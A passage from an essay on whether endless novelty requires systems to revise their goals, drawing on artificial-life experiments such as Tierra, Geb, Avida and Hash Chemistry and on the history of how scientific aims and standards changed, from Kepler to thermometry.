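A useless genotype can also persist by luck, so the experimenter runs a *neutral shadow* to set the threshold a₀. The shadow copies the timing of every birth and death in the real run but picks the parents at random. Usefulness doesn't affect survival in the shadow, so the experimenter sets a₀ at the point where long survival becomes more common in the real run than in the shadow.

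The long-term trends then put the system into one of three classes.

| Adaptive evolution | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Bounded | Zero | Zero |
| Bounded | Bounded | Positive | Bounded |
| Unbounded | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded |

Bedau and colleagues applied the statistics to Echo, John Holland's model of agents that gather resources, fight, trade and mate. They considered Echo an especially promising candidate, but it showed only bounded evolution, while the fossil record showed unbounded evolution. The comparison was uneven because the fossil record has no neutral shadow, so Bedau and colleagues assumed that any family that left fossils must have been well adapted.

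Later measures separate several things that might stop at different times. The 2019 MODES toolbox has separate measures of change, novelty, complexity and ecological diversity, and it filters out lineages that don't last. Its complexity measure counts the places in a genome that contribute to fitness, which is close to what Standish counted in Tierra.

### Geb and the dispute over passing

Channon's *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* reports the first artificial system to pass the test of Bedau and colleagues. Agents in this system, Geb, live on a 20-by-20 grid. Each has a small neural network that grows according to the agent's genes and takes inputs from the networks of nearby agents. The agents can turn, move forward, mate with the agent in front or kill it. No external score determines which agents reproduce, so selection comes entirely from their interactions.

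After Geb passed the test, Channon criticised the test's use of the shadow and devised a new correction that works component by component. Geb passed this version too. He also describes how Stout and Spector tried and failed to get intuitively unlifelike systems through the revised test, which is good evidence that it isn't trivial to pass.

Passing still doesn't prove that Geb would go on forever. Geb allows at most 20 nodes in each network and 400 agents in the world, so the number of genes in use at one time can't grow without limit. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) describes a later study in which Channon raised the limits on network size and world size together. The complexity of the most complex agents rose, but only logarithmically. If doubling both limits adds one unit of complexity, adding ten units requires limits about a thousand times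 larger.

The test also doesn't measure what kind of novelty a system produces. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) defends it as the best available method but points out that it can't distinguish innovations that build on earlier ones from mere recombinations. Packard and colleagues also discuss a simple system by Hintze that keeps generating new entities that are statistically much the same. I read Geb's result as evidence of continuing adaptation over the runs observed, which is a stronger result than Echo's but far from a demonstration of endless invention.

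### Running out of forms

The simplest explanation of a plateau is that the system has produced everything it can. *The Effects of Interaction Functions Between Two Cellular Automata* (2020) gives the example of a row of cells that all change by the same fixed rule. Ten cells that are each black or white have 1,024 possible states, so the row must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and then repeat the same sequence forever.

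This can't be the whole explanation for Tierra. Its language has 32 instructions, so there are 32⁸⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, possible programs of 80 instructions, and no run could try more than a tiny fraction of them. Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, observes that evolution in a finite space this large could be open-ended for all practical purposes. But there are far fewer distinct behaviours than programs, because many programs behave identically. Standish estimates that an 80-instruction organism with a complexity of 60 has 32²⁰, or about 10³⁰, equivalents.

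It's easier to see the space running out in quality-diversity search. Suppose an archive has 100 cells for robots of different heights and weights, and each new robot is equally likely to belong in any of them. Filling the first ten cells takes about 10 robots on average, while filling the last ten takes about 290. Progress therefore slows long before the archive is full, even though the search is working as well as ever. Once every reachable cell has a robot, the search can only replace robots with faster ones of similar height and weight. These refinements also end if there is a top speed.

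Novelty search, which tends to cover a bounded space evenly, also ends up revisiting old regions. Dividing each cell into four would give either search more cells to fill, but the new cells would only separate robots by finer differences in height and weight. Adding a dimension, such as the number of legs, would let the archive keep robots it previously discarded because a faster one shared their cell. It would still keep only the fastest robot in each cell.

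Hughes and colleagues expect POET to stop producing novelty for a similar reason. It keeps generating terrains and training agents on them, but its terrains have a fixed set of parameters, so it will plateau once the agents can handle every terrain those parameters allow.

### Worlds that don't grow with their inhabitants

A system can allow a vast range of possible organisms while its environment rewards few differences between them. Standish reports the common view that organisms in Tierra and Avida quickly adapted to a fairly simple environment and exhausted what it offered. In the basic version of Avida, the only trait that distinguishes organisms is how fast they reproduce. When researchers added a series of arithmetic tasks and rewarded success with extra processor time, the organisms became more complex.

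A richer environment doesn't always help. Ray also developed a version of Tierra that ran across the Internet, hoping the Internet's natural complexity would set off something like the Cambrian explosion, when many animal groups appeared rapidly about 540 million years ago. At the time of Standish's report, multicellular programs had stayed multicellular despite mutation, but Ray's team had not seen complexity grow.

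Taylor argues that both the richness of the world and organisms' means of using it matter. In biology, he says, the laws of physics and chemistry always allowed the extra possibilities, and organisms evolved ways to reach them, often through parts with several properties. A structure that evolution first favoured for one property may later prove useful for another, as when an enzyme can catalyse more than one reaction. The parts of most simulated organisms have only the few properties their programmers gave them, so evolution usually can't find new uses for them in this way.

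The rules for producing new organisms can also limit diversity. Standish, in *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, studied Ecolab, a mathematical model of species that compete and prey on one another. He concluded that diversity in Ecolab could keep growing only if the share of possible pairs of species that interact fell as the system evolved. But a new species inherits its parent's interactions and is as likely to gain one as to lose one, so this share doesn't fall and the number of species stays bounded. A different mutation rule might make the share fall, for example one in which a new species doesn't compete with its parent.

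*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA, the machine-learning agent whose novelty began to level off after about a month. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team trained it in a simulated three-dimensional world, where each task combines a landscape, a goal and rules for what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish when they touch and leave a purple cube behind. The agent has to discover hidden rules by trial and error. During training, a program favours tasks at the edge of the agent's ability, so they grow harder as the agent improves.

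Hughes and colleagues attribute AdA's levelling off to the limited richness of its tasks and the size of its neural network. They believe that with ten times as much computing power it would almost certainly no longer be open-ended. In the AdA experiments, agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks scored higher on unseen tasks than agents trained on a pool of 200 million, and the larger of two models benefited more from the larger pool. Scores also rose as the main part of the network grew from 6 million to 265 million parameters, but enlarging the network helped less when the tasks were too simple.

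In these experiments, the agent received a reward only for satisfying the goal of its current task. The results suggest that a larger network and a richer set of tasks can help an agent handle a wider range of tasks without changing that rule. But these results are scores on unseen tasks, usually from one run of each version, and they don't show how much later the novelty would have levelled off.

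### Criteria that organisms can meet for good

Taylor argues that organisms will get stuck at a local optimum if they don't interact and are evaluated by a fixed method. Better methods of mutation may free them, but they will still stop exploring once they all reach the best possible score. They will keep exploring only if what is adaptive keeps changing.

This may sound like an argument for goal revision, but Taylor's notation shows another possibility. He writes the evaluation as

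E(p, cₐ, c_b),

where p is the organism's form and behaviour, cₐ is its physical surroundings and c_b is the influence of other organisms. E can stay the same while cₐ and c_b change. A gazelle that could outrun every predator may be easy prey after the predators have become faster, although the gazelle and the rule that living animals can reproduce are both unchanged.

This also helps with a puzzle that Stout and Spector raised. They concluded that lasting innovation needs a measure of fitness that always changes yet keeps useful innovations useful, and they doubted that any simple measure could do both. In Taylor's scheme, the measure can be simple because most of the change comes from the surroundings. For example, good eyesight remains useful to a gazelle even as its predators' speed changes.

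Soros and Stanley proposed four conditions in 2014 that they considered necessary for open-ended evolution. As Hughes and colleagues summarise them:

1. Individuals must meet a minimal criterion before they can reproduce.
2. The evolution of new individuals must create new ways to meet that criterion.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves how to interact with the world.
4. The way the system represents individuals must not limit how complex they can become.

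Soros and Stanley built Chromaria, a world of coloured creatures, to test such conditions. A creature can reproduce only if it finds a place whose colours match its own well enough. It then becomes part of the landscape, so its colours give later creatures a new place to settle. Soros and Stanley reported that evolution did worse when they removed a condition. The second condition matters in this design because, if settled creatures left the landscape unchanged, their descendants would always have to match the original colours.

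Removing a condition in the Chromaria experiments can show that it matters in that one small world, but not that every open-ended system needs it or that the four conditions together are enough. The conditions don't require the creatures or the experimenters to revise the criterion. The rule about matching colours can stay the same while the creatures change the colours available to match.

### New levels of organisation

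Some of the largest changes in evolution, which biologists call *major transitions*, came when separate organisms joined into a new kind of individual, as when single cells formed animals. A simulation that fixes what counts as an individual can't produce these transitions, however long it runs. But Packard and colleagues note that John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who introduced the term, thought that the known transitions could easily not have happened and that there may be no more. A system might therefore keep producing new adaptations without producing new kinds of individual.

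Hiroki Sayama's Hash Chemistry allows new levels under a fixed rule. It scores groups of particles with a *hash function*, a fixed calculation that turns an input of any size into an arbitrary-looking number. Groups with higher scores tend to copy themselves. The function can score a single particle or a group of a thousand, so the programmer doesn't have to decide in advance how large an individual can be. With 1,000 particle types, there are 1,000 possible single particles, about 500,000 pairs and about 167 million groups of three. Sayama calls this growth in the number of possibilities a *cardinality leap*.

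*Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026) reviews the versions of the simulation built so far. In the original, groups of nearby particles grew more complex only up to a point, and the simulation ran very slowly. A version without space, in which two randomly chosen groups compete at a time, kept adapting and its groups grew in size without bound, but it showed little diversity. A third version used a grid but produced no meaningful adaptation. In the fourth, an individual is a connected pattern of cells on a grid, and the winner of each contest copies itself, with some errors, over the loser's location.

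Horiguchi and Sayama ran this fourth version for 20,000 steps on grids of different sizes. The table gives averages of ten runs. They counted a run as runaway growth if its average pattern ended larger than 100 cells.

| Side of the grid, in cells | Average pattern, in cells | Largest pattern, in cells | Runs with runaway growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.9 | 6.8 | 0% |
| 300 | 2.6 | 13.9 | 0% |
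| 320 | 1,855 | 34,111 | 50% |
| 400 | 2,657 | 74,601 | 70% |

The difference between small and large grids came from the edges. A copy that overlaps the edge loses whatever falls outside, which stops patterns on small grids from becoming large enough to take over. With opposite edges joined, 29 of 30 runs showed runaway growth, including runs on small grids. The scoring rule stayed the same, so changing only the shape of the space removed a plateau in size.

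The runaway growth did not produce endless novelty, however. One pattern came to dominate, filled about 65 per cent of the grid and then stopped growing. It won largely because the program picks contestants by choosing cells at random, which gives larger patterns more chances to compete and copy themselves. Although the scoring rule had not changed, the pattern's success depended less and less on its hash score, until the score no longer determined what survived.

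In separate experiments on a smaller grid, the researchers sometimes scored the two competing patterns jointly instead of individually. A pattern could then beat one rival but lose to another, so no single pattern was best against all rivals. The system produced the widest variety of patterns when about 40 per cent of contests were scored jointly, but patterns stayed small when all of them were.

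### Short runs and blind measures

An apparent plateau may only mean that the experiment ended too soon. Standish concedes that his Tierra run was not especially long and that complexity might take much longer to build up in the unused parts of the programs. On Hash Chemistry's larger grids, runaway growth began at unpredictable times, and more runs kept reaching it. Someone who stopped a run early could have recorded a plateau just before its largest change.

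More complex organisms can also slow a simulation down. In *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System*, Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Ofria (2024) simulated digital cells that could form groups. The simulation ran for 101 three-hour periods. The first covered 176,816 updates of the world, but the last covered only 41,920. A plot of novelty against hours of computing would have made evolution seem to slow down even if the rate of novelty per update had stayed the same.

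Running a system for longer helps only if evolution can still reach something new. The row of ten cells has only 1,024 states, and POET can create only terrains that its parameters can describe, however long they run.

The choice of measure can also hide novelty. Moreno and colleagues followed one population through ten visibly different body forms and found that novelty, complexity and adaptation were only loosely related and sometimes moved in different directions. They picked this population out of 40 for its unusual shape, so it may not be typical. On Hash Chemistry's small grids, the size of patterns levelled off while the total number of different patterns kept rising. Packard and colleagues note that statistics can cover only the kinds of entity that someone specified in advance. A count of genotypes therefore might not show when groups of organisms began to reproduce as units.

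But a measure can also show novelty where there's little of interest. With 1,000 types of cell, Hash Chemistry has about 20 billion possible patterns of just three connected cells, so the number of patterns seen could rise for a very long time without producing anything more interesting than new combinations of types. The small-grid result is therefore weak evidence of open-endedness. Standish's finding about Tierra is harder to dismiss as an artefact of the measure, because he measured complexity directly and found no increase, and others had observed that Tierra and Avida ran out of new forms.

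### How far changing goals would help

In several of these experiments, researchers moved or removed a plateau by enlarging the world. They gave Avida's organisms new tasks and joined the edges of Hash Chemistry's grid. A richer set of tasks extended what the AdA agent could do. The basic criterion stayed the same each time: leaving descendants in Avida, winning contests in Hash Chemistry and satisfying the current goal in AdA.

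Avida is the most debatable case, because its researchers also decided what would earn extra processor time. I think this is closer to adding a new food plant to an island than to giving the organisms new objectives. Birds that can eat the plant will have more chicks, and their descendants may develop stronger beaks, but natural selection works as it did before. Still, people had to keep adding tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that Avida could have continued without someone outside it choosing the next one.

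The biosphere is the strongest case against the view that novelty requires goal revision. Animals have goals, but natural selection has none to revise. Packard and colleagues say scientists generally assume that the biosphere is still producing novelty, because the same mechanisms are still at work. The fossil record also passes the test that Echo failed.

Part of that success may come from changes in the environment. Standish estimated how the break-up of Pangaea, the single continent that existed about 300 million years ago, affected diversity. If the number of species on a continent grows with its area to the power 0.3, six continents of equal size together have 6^0.7, or about 3.5, times as many species as one continent with the same total area. He considered this a significant part of the growth in diversity since then. Like a change in the shape of Hash Chemistry's grid, the break-up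 of a continent allows more diversity without changing what selection favors.

The biosphere is only one example, and its history so far is finite. Standish adds that we could only have evolved on a planet where life became complex, so Earth's record may tell us little about how often evolution keeps going. No one could reproduce the biosphere with a larger archive either, since it has had billions of years and all of chemistry to work with.

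None of these experiments compared a system that revised its goals with one that had a richer world and a fixed criterion, so they can't rule out that goal revision would help. It might be useful when nobody can enlarge the world. Taylor allows for organisms that change the evaluation itself, as in farming and eugenics, where an intelligent species decides which organisms breed. But farming is only about ten thousand years old, so almost all of the biosphere's novelty came before it.

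## How the aims and standards of science have changed

Natural selection keeps producing novelty but has no aims to revise. Scientists have also produced novelty for centuries, and they do have aims, so the history of science may show whether people who keep making discoveries also end up changing what they want to discover.

Astronomers in Johannes Kepler's time changed their theories, methods, standards and aims, which are easy to confuse. Kepler changed the *theory* of planetary motion by replacing circular orbits with ellipses. Galileo and others changed the *methods* of astronomy by using telescopes. A *standard* specifies how well a theory must do to be acceptable. Kepler raised one when he rejected his own model of Mars over an error that earlier astronomers would have tolerated, eight minutes of arc, or about a quarter of the width of the full Moon. An *aim* is what inquirers ultimately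 want from their theories. Many of Kepler's predecessors wanted only to predict where the planets would appear, while Kepler also wanted to know what moved them.

Scientists revise their goals when they change their aims, but not when they change only their theories or methods. A new standard is harder to classify. Astronomers who demand smaller errors may want something new, or they may have the same aim as before and better instruments. *Epistemic Values in Science* (Iranzo, 1995) gives a clearer example of a change of aim. In some periods, researchers hoped to show the perfection of nature and so the power and intelligence of its Creator, which few scientists now try to do.

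### Invisible particles and fluids

Isaac Newton refused to invent hypotheses about the cause of gravity, and many eighteenth-century natural philosophers made his refusal a rule. They held that a scientist should generalise from observed phenomena by induction and not postulate things that nobody can observe.

Some broke the rule. David Hartley explained sensation by the vibrations of tiny particles in the nerves, Georges-Louis Le Sage explained gravity by streams of invisible particles that push bodies together, and Roger Boscovich built matter out of points that attract and repel one another. Iranzo takes this case from the philosopher Larry Laudan's *Science and Values* (1984). When critics objected, the three kept their theories and worked out a different method to defend them. In this *method of hypothesis*, a scientist supposes that something invisible exists, deduces what people would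 observe if it did, and checks whether they do. John Herschel and William Whewell later argued that the official aims of science conflicted with the theories scientists preferred, and they favored the theories.

Research on light showed what the method could do. In 1818, Siméon-Denis Poisson showed that Augustin Fresnel's wave theory implied a bright spot in the middle of a round object's shadow. Poisson considered this absurd, but François Arago looked for the spot and found it. Laudan argues in *The epistemology of light* (1981) that debates about the ether and other "subtle fluids" had a far-reaching influence on philosophy, and connects them with the nineteenth-century revision of empiricist method.

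A successful prediction of this kind is a good reason to trust a hypothesis, and someone who wanted reliable knowledge could adopt the method without changing their aim. But a different hypothesis might predict the same spot, so the method can't deliver certainty, and those who had hoped for certainty had to accept less. The method also wasn't new. René Descartes had compared nature to a clock whose works are hidden, so we can only guess at what moves the hands. Laudan's *Science and hypothesis* (1981), which traces the comparison's influence on English writers between 1650 and 1670, describes a "waxing and waning" of the method rather than a single change.

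### Gravity without a mechanism

Descartes's followers wanted science to make nature intelligible, which for them meant explaining every change by matter pushing on matter. In their theory, a whirlpool of fine matter carries the planets around the Sun. Newton's theory gave a law for the strength of gravity but no mechanism, and the Cartesians complained that a force acting across empty space was unintelligible. Newton himself wrote in a 1693 letter that it was absurd to think one body could act on another through a vacuum with nothing to convey the force.

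According to Iranzo's report of Laudan's account, by the 1740s the Cartesians could not convincingly show that action by contact was any more intelligible than action at a distance. We see one billiard ball hit another and the second roll away, but it isn't obvious why motion should pass between them. Despite serious attempts, no available theory had got rid of every such puzzling notion. Laudan concludes that it had become reasonable to stop demanding intelligibility.

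However, part of the demand came back. In the nineteenth century, Michael Faraday and James Clerk Maxwell explained electric and magnetic forces by a field that passes an influence from each place to its neighbours. Einstein's general relativity did the same for gravity in 1915. Physicists no longer required matter to push on matter, but they could again explain these forces without having them jump across space. They seem to have set aside part of the old aim while no theory could meet it, and taken it up again when one could.

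### A proof too long to read

The *four-colour theorem* states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof in 1976. They assumed that some map needs five colours and considered such a map with the fewest regions. They listed well over a thousand arrangements of regions and showed that this map must contain at least one of them. A computer then showed that, whichever arrangement the map contained, it could be shrunk to a smaller map that also needs five colours. This contradicts the choice of the smallest map, so no map needs five. The computer ran for more than a thousand hours, and nobody could check all its work by hand.

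The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians who accepted the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem had changed what they meant by a proof. Mathematicians could in principle read earlier proofs from beginning to end, he said, but this one relied on something like an experiment with a machine. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that being able to read a proof is part of how people check it, not what makes it a proof, so mathematicians had changed a method without changing their standard of proof.

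Reading a proof had never guaranteed that it was correct. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four colour theorem in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the mistake in it only eleven years later. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a version of the computer proof in which a general-purpose program checks every logical step. This made an error much less likely, but it didn't help anyone see why four colours are enough.

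The mathematician William Thurston suggested in 1994 that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem. People wanted to understand it as well as know that it was true. A good traditional proof often provides both, so mathematicians had seldom needed to decide which they cared about more. They now count the theorem as proved, but many would still welcome a proof they could follow, so they seem to have relaxed their standard for proof while still aiming for both knowledge and understanding.

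### Kuhn's shared values

Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian of science, proposed an explanation for how scientists can share standards and still disagree. His *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977) lists five characteristics of a good theory. It should be accurate, consistent with itself and with other accepted theories, broad in scope, simple, and fruitful in suggesting new findings.

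Accuracy, consistency and simplicity are each vague standards, and they can conflict. Copernicus's system, which put the Sun at the centre, was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because the physics of the time explained falling stones and water pumps on the assumption that the Earth stands still. Which system was simpler depended on the measure used. Calculating a planet's position took about as much work in either system, but Copernicus needed only one circle per planet to explain the general pattern of its motion, while Ptolemy needed two. Kuhn considers this difference vital to Kepler's and Galileo's choices, although most professional astronomers spent their time calculating positions.

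Even when scientists agree that accuracy matters, each of two competing theories can be more accurate about different things. The oxygen theory of burning accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions. The older phlogiston theory barely addressed these weights, but it could explain why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. Chemists had to decide which kind of accuracy mattered more, and Kuhn argues that they could disagree about this without violating any shared criterion.

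Kuhn also argued that accuracy, scope and fruitfulness are permanent values of science if the list is kept short and the wording vague, but that their application and relative weight have varied a great deal over time. Numerical agreement with observation once mattered mainly in astronomy. It became a requirement in mechanics in the seventeenth century, in chemistry and the study of heat around 1800, and in much of biology only in the twentieth century. He added that scientists learn these values partly from experience with their theories.

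Whether the scientists Kuhn describes changed their aims depends on how specifically we describe those aims. The aim "be accurate" has lasted since antiquity, but it would hardly have helped anyone in 1600 predict what a chemist of 1850 would accept. "Match the measured weights" would have helped much more, but it has not always been a rule of chemistry.

### Theories, methods and aims that correct one another

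Kuhn left it rather unclear how a scientist could have good reasons for changing a value. Laudan's *Science and Values* tries to explain how. Laudan begins with what he calls the hierarchical model, in which scientists settle disputes about facts by appealing to shared methods, and disputes about methods by appealing to shared aims. In this model, scientists who disagree about aims have nothing further to appeal to.

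Laudan replaces the hierarchy with a *reticulated*, or net-like, model, in which theories, methods and aims can each give scientists a reason to change the others. For example, when medical researchers learned that patients often improve merely because they expect to, they had a reason to hide from patients which treatment they were getting. The discovery changed the researchers' method but not their aim of finding out which treatments work.

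He gives two grounds for criticising an aim. One is that nobody can achieve it, and he distinguishes three versions of this charge:

| Charge | Laudan's example |
|---|---|
| Logic or the laws of nature rule the aim out | Infallible knowledge |
| Its supporters can't say clearly what it is | Simplicity or elegance |
| Nobody could tell whether they had reached it or come closer | The truth of a theory |

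The other ground is that the aim conflicts with what scientists do, as when they officially rejected invisible entities but admired theories full of them. Iranzo points out that such a conflict doesn't settle whether to give up the aim or the theory. Eighteenth-century critics could have kept their aim and rejected Boscovich's theory.

Laudan's rule against unreachable aims is probably too strict. In *Critical Comments on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Aims*, Cíntora objects that it excludes ideals and fails to separate difficult goals from impossible ones. People often pursue an ideal because they can't say in advance how close to it would be good enough. Iranzo compares truth with equality and freedom, which we can reasonably seek without expecting to realise them completely. He also suggests distinguishing the meanings of simplicity, such as fewer kinds of entity or fewer basic principles,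 and judging each one separately.

Lugg (1986), in *An Alternative to the Traditional Model?*, raises a more basic problem, which is that a defender of the hierarchy could treat Laudan's two grounds as "metagoals", permanent standards for judging all other aims. This would give the model a fixed top level. Laudan could answer that scientists may revise these two standards too, but he would need to explain what could give them a reason to. Lugg also argues that the facts only limit which aims make sense and don't justify any of them. For example, learning that perpetual motion is impossible gives an engineer a reason to stop pursuing it, but not a reason to build bridges instead.

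### Whether progress needs something fixed

John Worrall, another philosopher of science, thought that Laudan had allowed too much to change. In a 1988 review, quoted in *Normative naturalism and the challenge of relativism* (Sankey, 1996), he argues that if every principle for judging theories can change, we can say only that science has progressed by the standards we now happen to hold. People with other standards could deny it, and neither side would be mistaken. He saw fixed principles of appraisal as "the only alternative to relativism".

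Laudan answered in 1989 that keeping a standard for a long time does nothing to justify it. If astrologers had cast horoscopes by the same rules since Babylon, that would not make the rules any better. We need to show that some methods work better than others, and if we can, it makes no difference that scientists three centuries ago used different ones.

To show this, Laudan treats each method as a claim about means and ends. A rule against patching up a theory with arbitrary exceptions becomes "If you want theories that take risks, avoid arbitrary exceptions", which researchers can check against the record. Worrall replied that relying on the record needs a justification too, as does whatever justifies it, so scientists must eventually assert some basic principles of rationality without justification. His argument has the same structure as the regress that ends at a rule no program can alter.

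Laudan had already offered a principle to stop the regress. If one kind of action has consistently promoted an aim in the past and a rival kind has not, we should expect the same in future. He thought that philosophers of every school could accept this principle, and that if it were unsound, no general rule would be sound. Sankey concedes that a determined sceptic can still ask what justifies the principle. He replies that working scientists never demand such ultimate justification, and that the principle is open to revision.

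Laudan and Worrall disagree less than they seem to. Laudan claimed only that scientists had changed some central principles and that none is in theory immune to change. The principle he used to judge those changes looks a lot like the fixed core that Worrall wanted.

Laudan's answer works better for methods than for aims, because his principle compares ways of reaching the same aim and can't show that one aim is better than another. We can sometimes judge a change of aim by the old aim as well as the new. Newton's theory predicted the motions of the planets better than Ptolemy's, so an astronomer who cared only about accurate tables would have called it progress. A Cartesian could agree about the tables and still say that science had lost something. Such comparisons don't require a standard that everyone has always held, but they don't settle who is right when the old and new standards disagree.

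### Thermometers that corrected thermometers

In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, describes how people can improve a standard without a better one to check it against. The early makers of thermometers couldn't test whether their instruments were right, because that would have required a thermometer they already trusted.

People first judged temperature by how hot or cold things felt. In the seventeenth century, investigators made thermoscopes, tubes without a scale in which air or liquid expanded with heat. Thermoscopes agreed with sensation often enough that people came to place some trust in them, and then used them to correct sensation. For example, lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one, but the thermoscope reading is the same in either case.

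Thermometer makers needed fixed points, such as the boiling point of water, to mark a scale on the tube. Using thermometers calibrated on the assumption that water always boils at the same temperature, they found that its boiling point varied slightly with the air pressure and the vessel. In 1777, a committee of the Royal Society in London recommended using the steam above the water instead, because its temperature was steadier.

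Thermometers filled with different liquids then gave different readings. If someone marks 0 and 100 on a mercury and an alcohol thermometer at the same two fixed points, the alcohol one reads about 44 when the mercury one reads 50. In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault tested types of thermometer without deciding which was right, by requiring that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much more closely. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used the theory of heat engines to define temperature without reference to any particular substance. He and James Joule used ordinary thermometers to show how far gas thermometers departed from the new definition.

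Chang calls this process *epistemic iteration*. At each stage, people use the standard they already have to build one that is better by some measure, such as precision or consistency. They may then use the new standard to correct the old one. He compares this with calculating a square root by repeated approximation. To find the square root of 2, we can start with 1, average 1 and 2/1 to get 1.5, then average 1.5 and 2/1.5 to get about 1.417. The next step gives about 1.4142. But the square root of 2 has a definite value before anyone starts, whereas nobody in 1650 had a definition of temperature precise enough to serve as a target for later instruments.

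The history of thermometry supports Laudan's view that the parts of science can correct one another, and it answers part of Worrall's worry. Almost everything in the procedure changed, including the definition of temperature, yet each generation could show the previous one why its new instrument was better, because they all wanted readings that agreed with one another. Regnault turned this existing aim into an explicit test.

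### New aims or better means

One way to tell a new aim from a better means to an old one is to ask whether earlier inquirers would have accepted the change if they had known what their successors knew. The makers of thermoscopes would surely have welcomed Regnault's air thermometers. A cautious Newtonian might have accepted the method of hypothesis after seeing Poisson's bright spot. But a committed Cartesian of 1690 might still have said that Newton's theory explained nothing, despite all its successes.

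Laudan himself later stressed continuity, arguing in *The Epistemic, the Cognitive, and the Social* that scientists have always expected more of a theory than truth, including broad scope and the ability to explain the known facts in its field. Galileo rejected Ptolemy's astronomy because it couldn't explain why Jupiter has moons. Three and a half centuries later, in the 1960s, cosmologists rejected the steady-state theory for the same kind of reason, because it couldn't explain a faint radiation that fills the sky. Laudan says we can't conceive of a functioning science without such values.

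He also argues briefly that scope is separate from truth. "All planets move in ellipses" implies "Mars moves in an ellipse", so the claim about Mars is at least as likely to be true. Scientists would still rather have the general law, which means they must want something besides truth. Sankey, in *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, takes a different view of what lasts, treating the norms of scientific method as reliable means of arriving at the truth. If he is right, many changes of standard are improvements in those means. Both views allow a great deal to change while the aims last.

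The evidence suggests that a few broad aims of science have lasted, while scientists have revised the narrower ones that decide which theories they accept and have dropped some aims altogether, such as certainty. Understanding could count as a lasting aim, but it excludes hardly anything, since a Cartesian who explained the planets' motion by whirlpools and a Newtonian who explained it by a law of force could both claim to understand it. Reliable prediction excludes more and is a better candidate for a lasting aim in physics and astronomy, though it has less to do with why mathematicians wanted a readable proof.

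These episodes can't show how often aims change, because there are only a handful of them and philosophers chose them to make a point. *Review of Larry Laudan, Science and Values* argues that Laudan never systematically sets out what cognitive values are, which makes it hard to say when one has replaced another. *The Laws of Scientific Change* reports the argument that historians and philosophers of science have never, as a community, accepted a general account of scientific change.

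Hartley, Le Sage and Boscovich produced theories that conflicted with the prevailing standard, and Herschel and Whewell defended a new standard afterwards. In this case, at least, the new theories came before the change in the official aim, though that change may have made later work on atoms and fields more respectable.

### Who made the changes

None of these changes was the work of one person. Hartley published in 1749, and Herschel and Whewell wrote their main works on method in the 1830s and 1840s. The Cartesians opposed Newton's physics for more than half a century after the *Principia*. More than two hundred years passed between the first thermoscopes and Kelvin's definition of temperature.

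Scientists did not usually meet to debate what science was for. Lugg observes that they rarely go from disputing facts to discussing methods, and even more rarely to discussing aims. They mostly argue about the case at hand, find weaknesses in their opponents' views, borrow the strong points and gradually move closer together. A new standard can emerge this way without anyone proposing it.

Kuhn thought that a scientific community benefits when its members weigh the same values differently. If everyone applied one exact formula, they would all abandon a new theory while it was still weak, or all abandon the old one before properly testing its rival. Because they disagree, some develop the new theory while others keep improving the old one. Scientific education keeps this disagreement within limits, and *Thomas Kuhn's Theory of Rationality* describes how that education shapes the way individuals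 apply the shared values.

Training also allows a community to change its standards without many of its members changing their minds. Newton kept looking for a cause of gravity for much of his life, but many of his eighteenth-century readers, who had learned physics from his law, were content to calculate with it.

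## Whether endless novelty requires goal revision

A computer program can print every possible text in order of length. With an alphabet of 30 characters, it prints 30 texts of one character, then 900 of two, then 27,000 of three, and so on, without ever repeating itself or stopping. It has no goals and never scores or revises anything, but it eventually prints every poem, every proof and the design of every machine that anyone could describe in writing.

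Novelty alone therefore doesn't require goals, let alone a change of goals. But the program would be useless. At a billion texts per second, it would get through every text of up to ten characters in about a week, and then need about 11 trillion years to get through those of up to twenty. Nothing in the program distinguishes a proof from the nonsense printed before and after it. Anyone who thinks that novelty requires goal revision must therefore mean novelty that is worth having and that a system can find at a feasible cost. The argument for this view has five steps:

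1. To keep producing worthwhile novelty, a system needs a criterion that keeps telling the promising from the trivial.
2. Any fixed criterion is eventually exhausted or outgrown.
3. So the criterion must change.
4. Only the innovating system can change it well enough.
5. So the system must revise its own ultimate aims.

The text-listing program is good evidence for premise 1. Hiring readers to pick out the good texts wouldn't help, because the printing alone takes too long. The criterion has to influence what the system makes next, but it doesn't have to be a goal of the system. Natural selection, for example, influences what the biosphere produces next without aiming at anything.

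### Whether every fixed criterion runs out

A criterion is exhausted when nothing new can satisfy it, and outgrown when things no longer worth having still satisfy it. Some measures of interestingness fit premise 2 well. A list of 180 textbook entries can reward a program only until the program has recovered them all, and a judge that never updates may keep approving the same bridge in new scenery. The failure of deceptive objectives supports the premise only for criteria that measure closeness to a target.

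Other findings count against the claim that endless novelty requires goal revision. An agent facing the endless row of switches can keep acquiring useful information under a reward that never changes. Measures such as compression progress select different things as the learner learns, although the formula stays the same. Researchers moved several plateaus in artificial worlds by enlarging the world without changing the basic criterion.

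Taylor points out that a finite space can be too large to exhaust in practice. There are about 4 × 10²¹ tunes of twenty notes on a twelve-note scale. Even if a listener could hum only one in a billion of them, the fixed-rule melody machine would still have nearly 4 trillion to write. Listeners would probably tire of its tunes long before it ran out.

### Rules that change with the state

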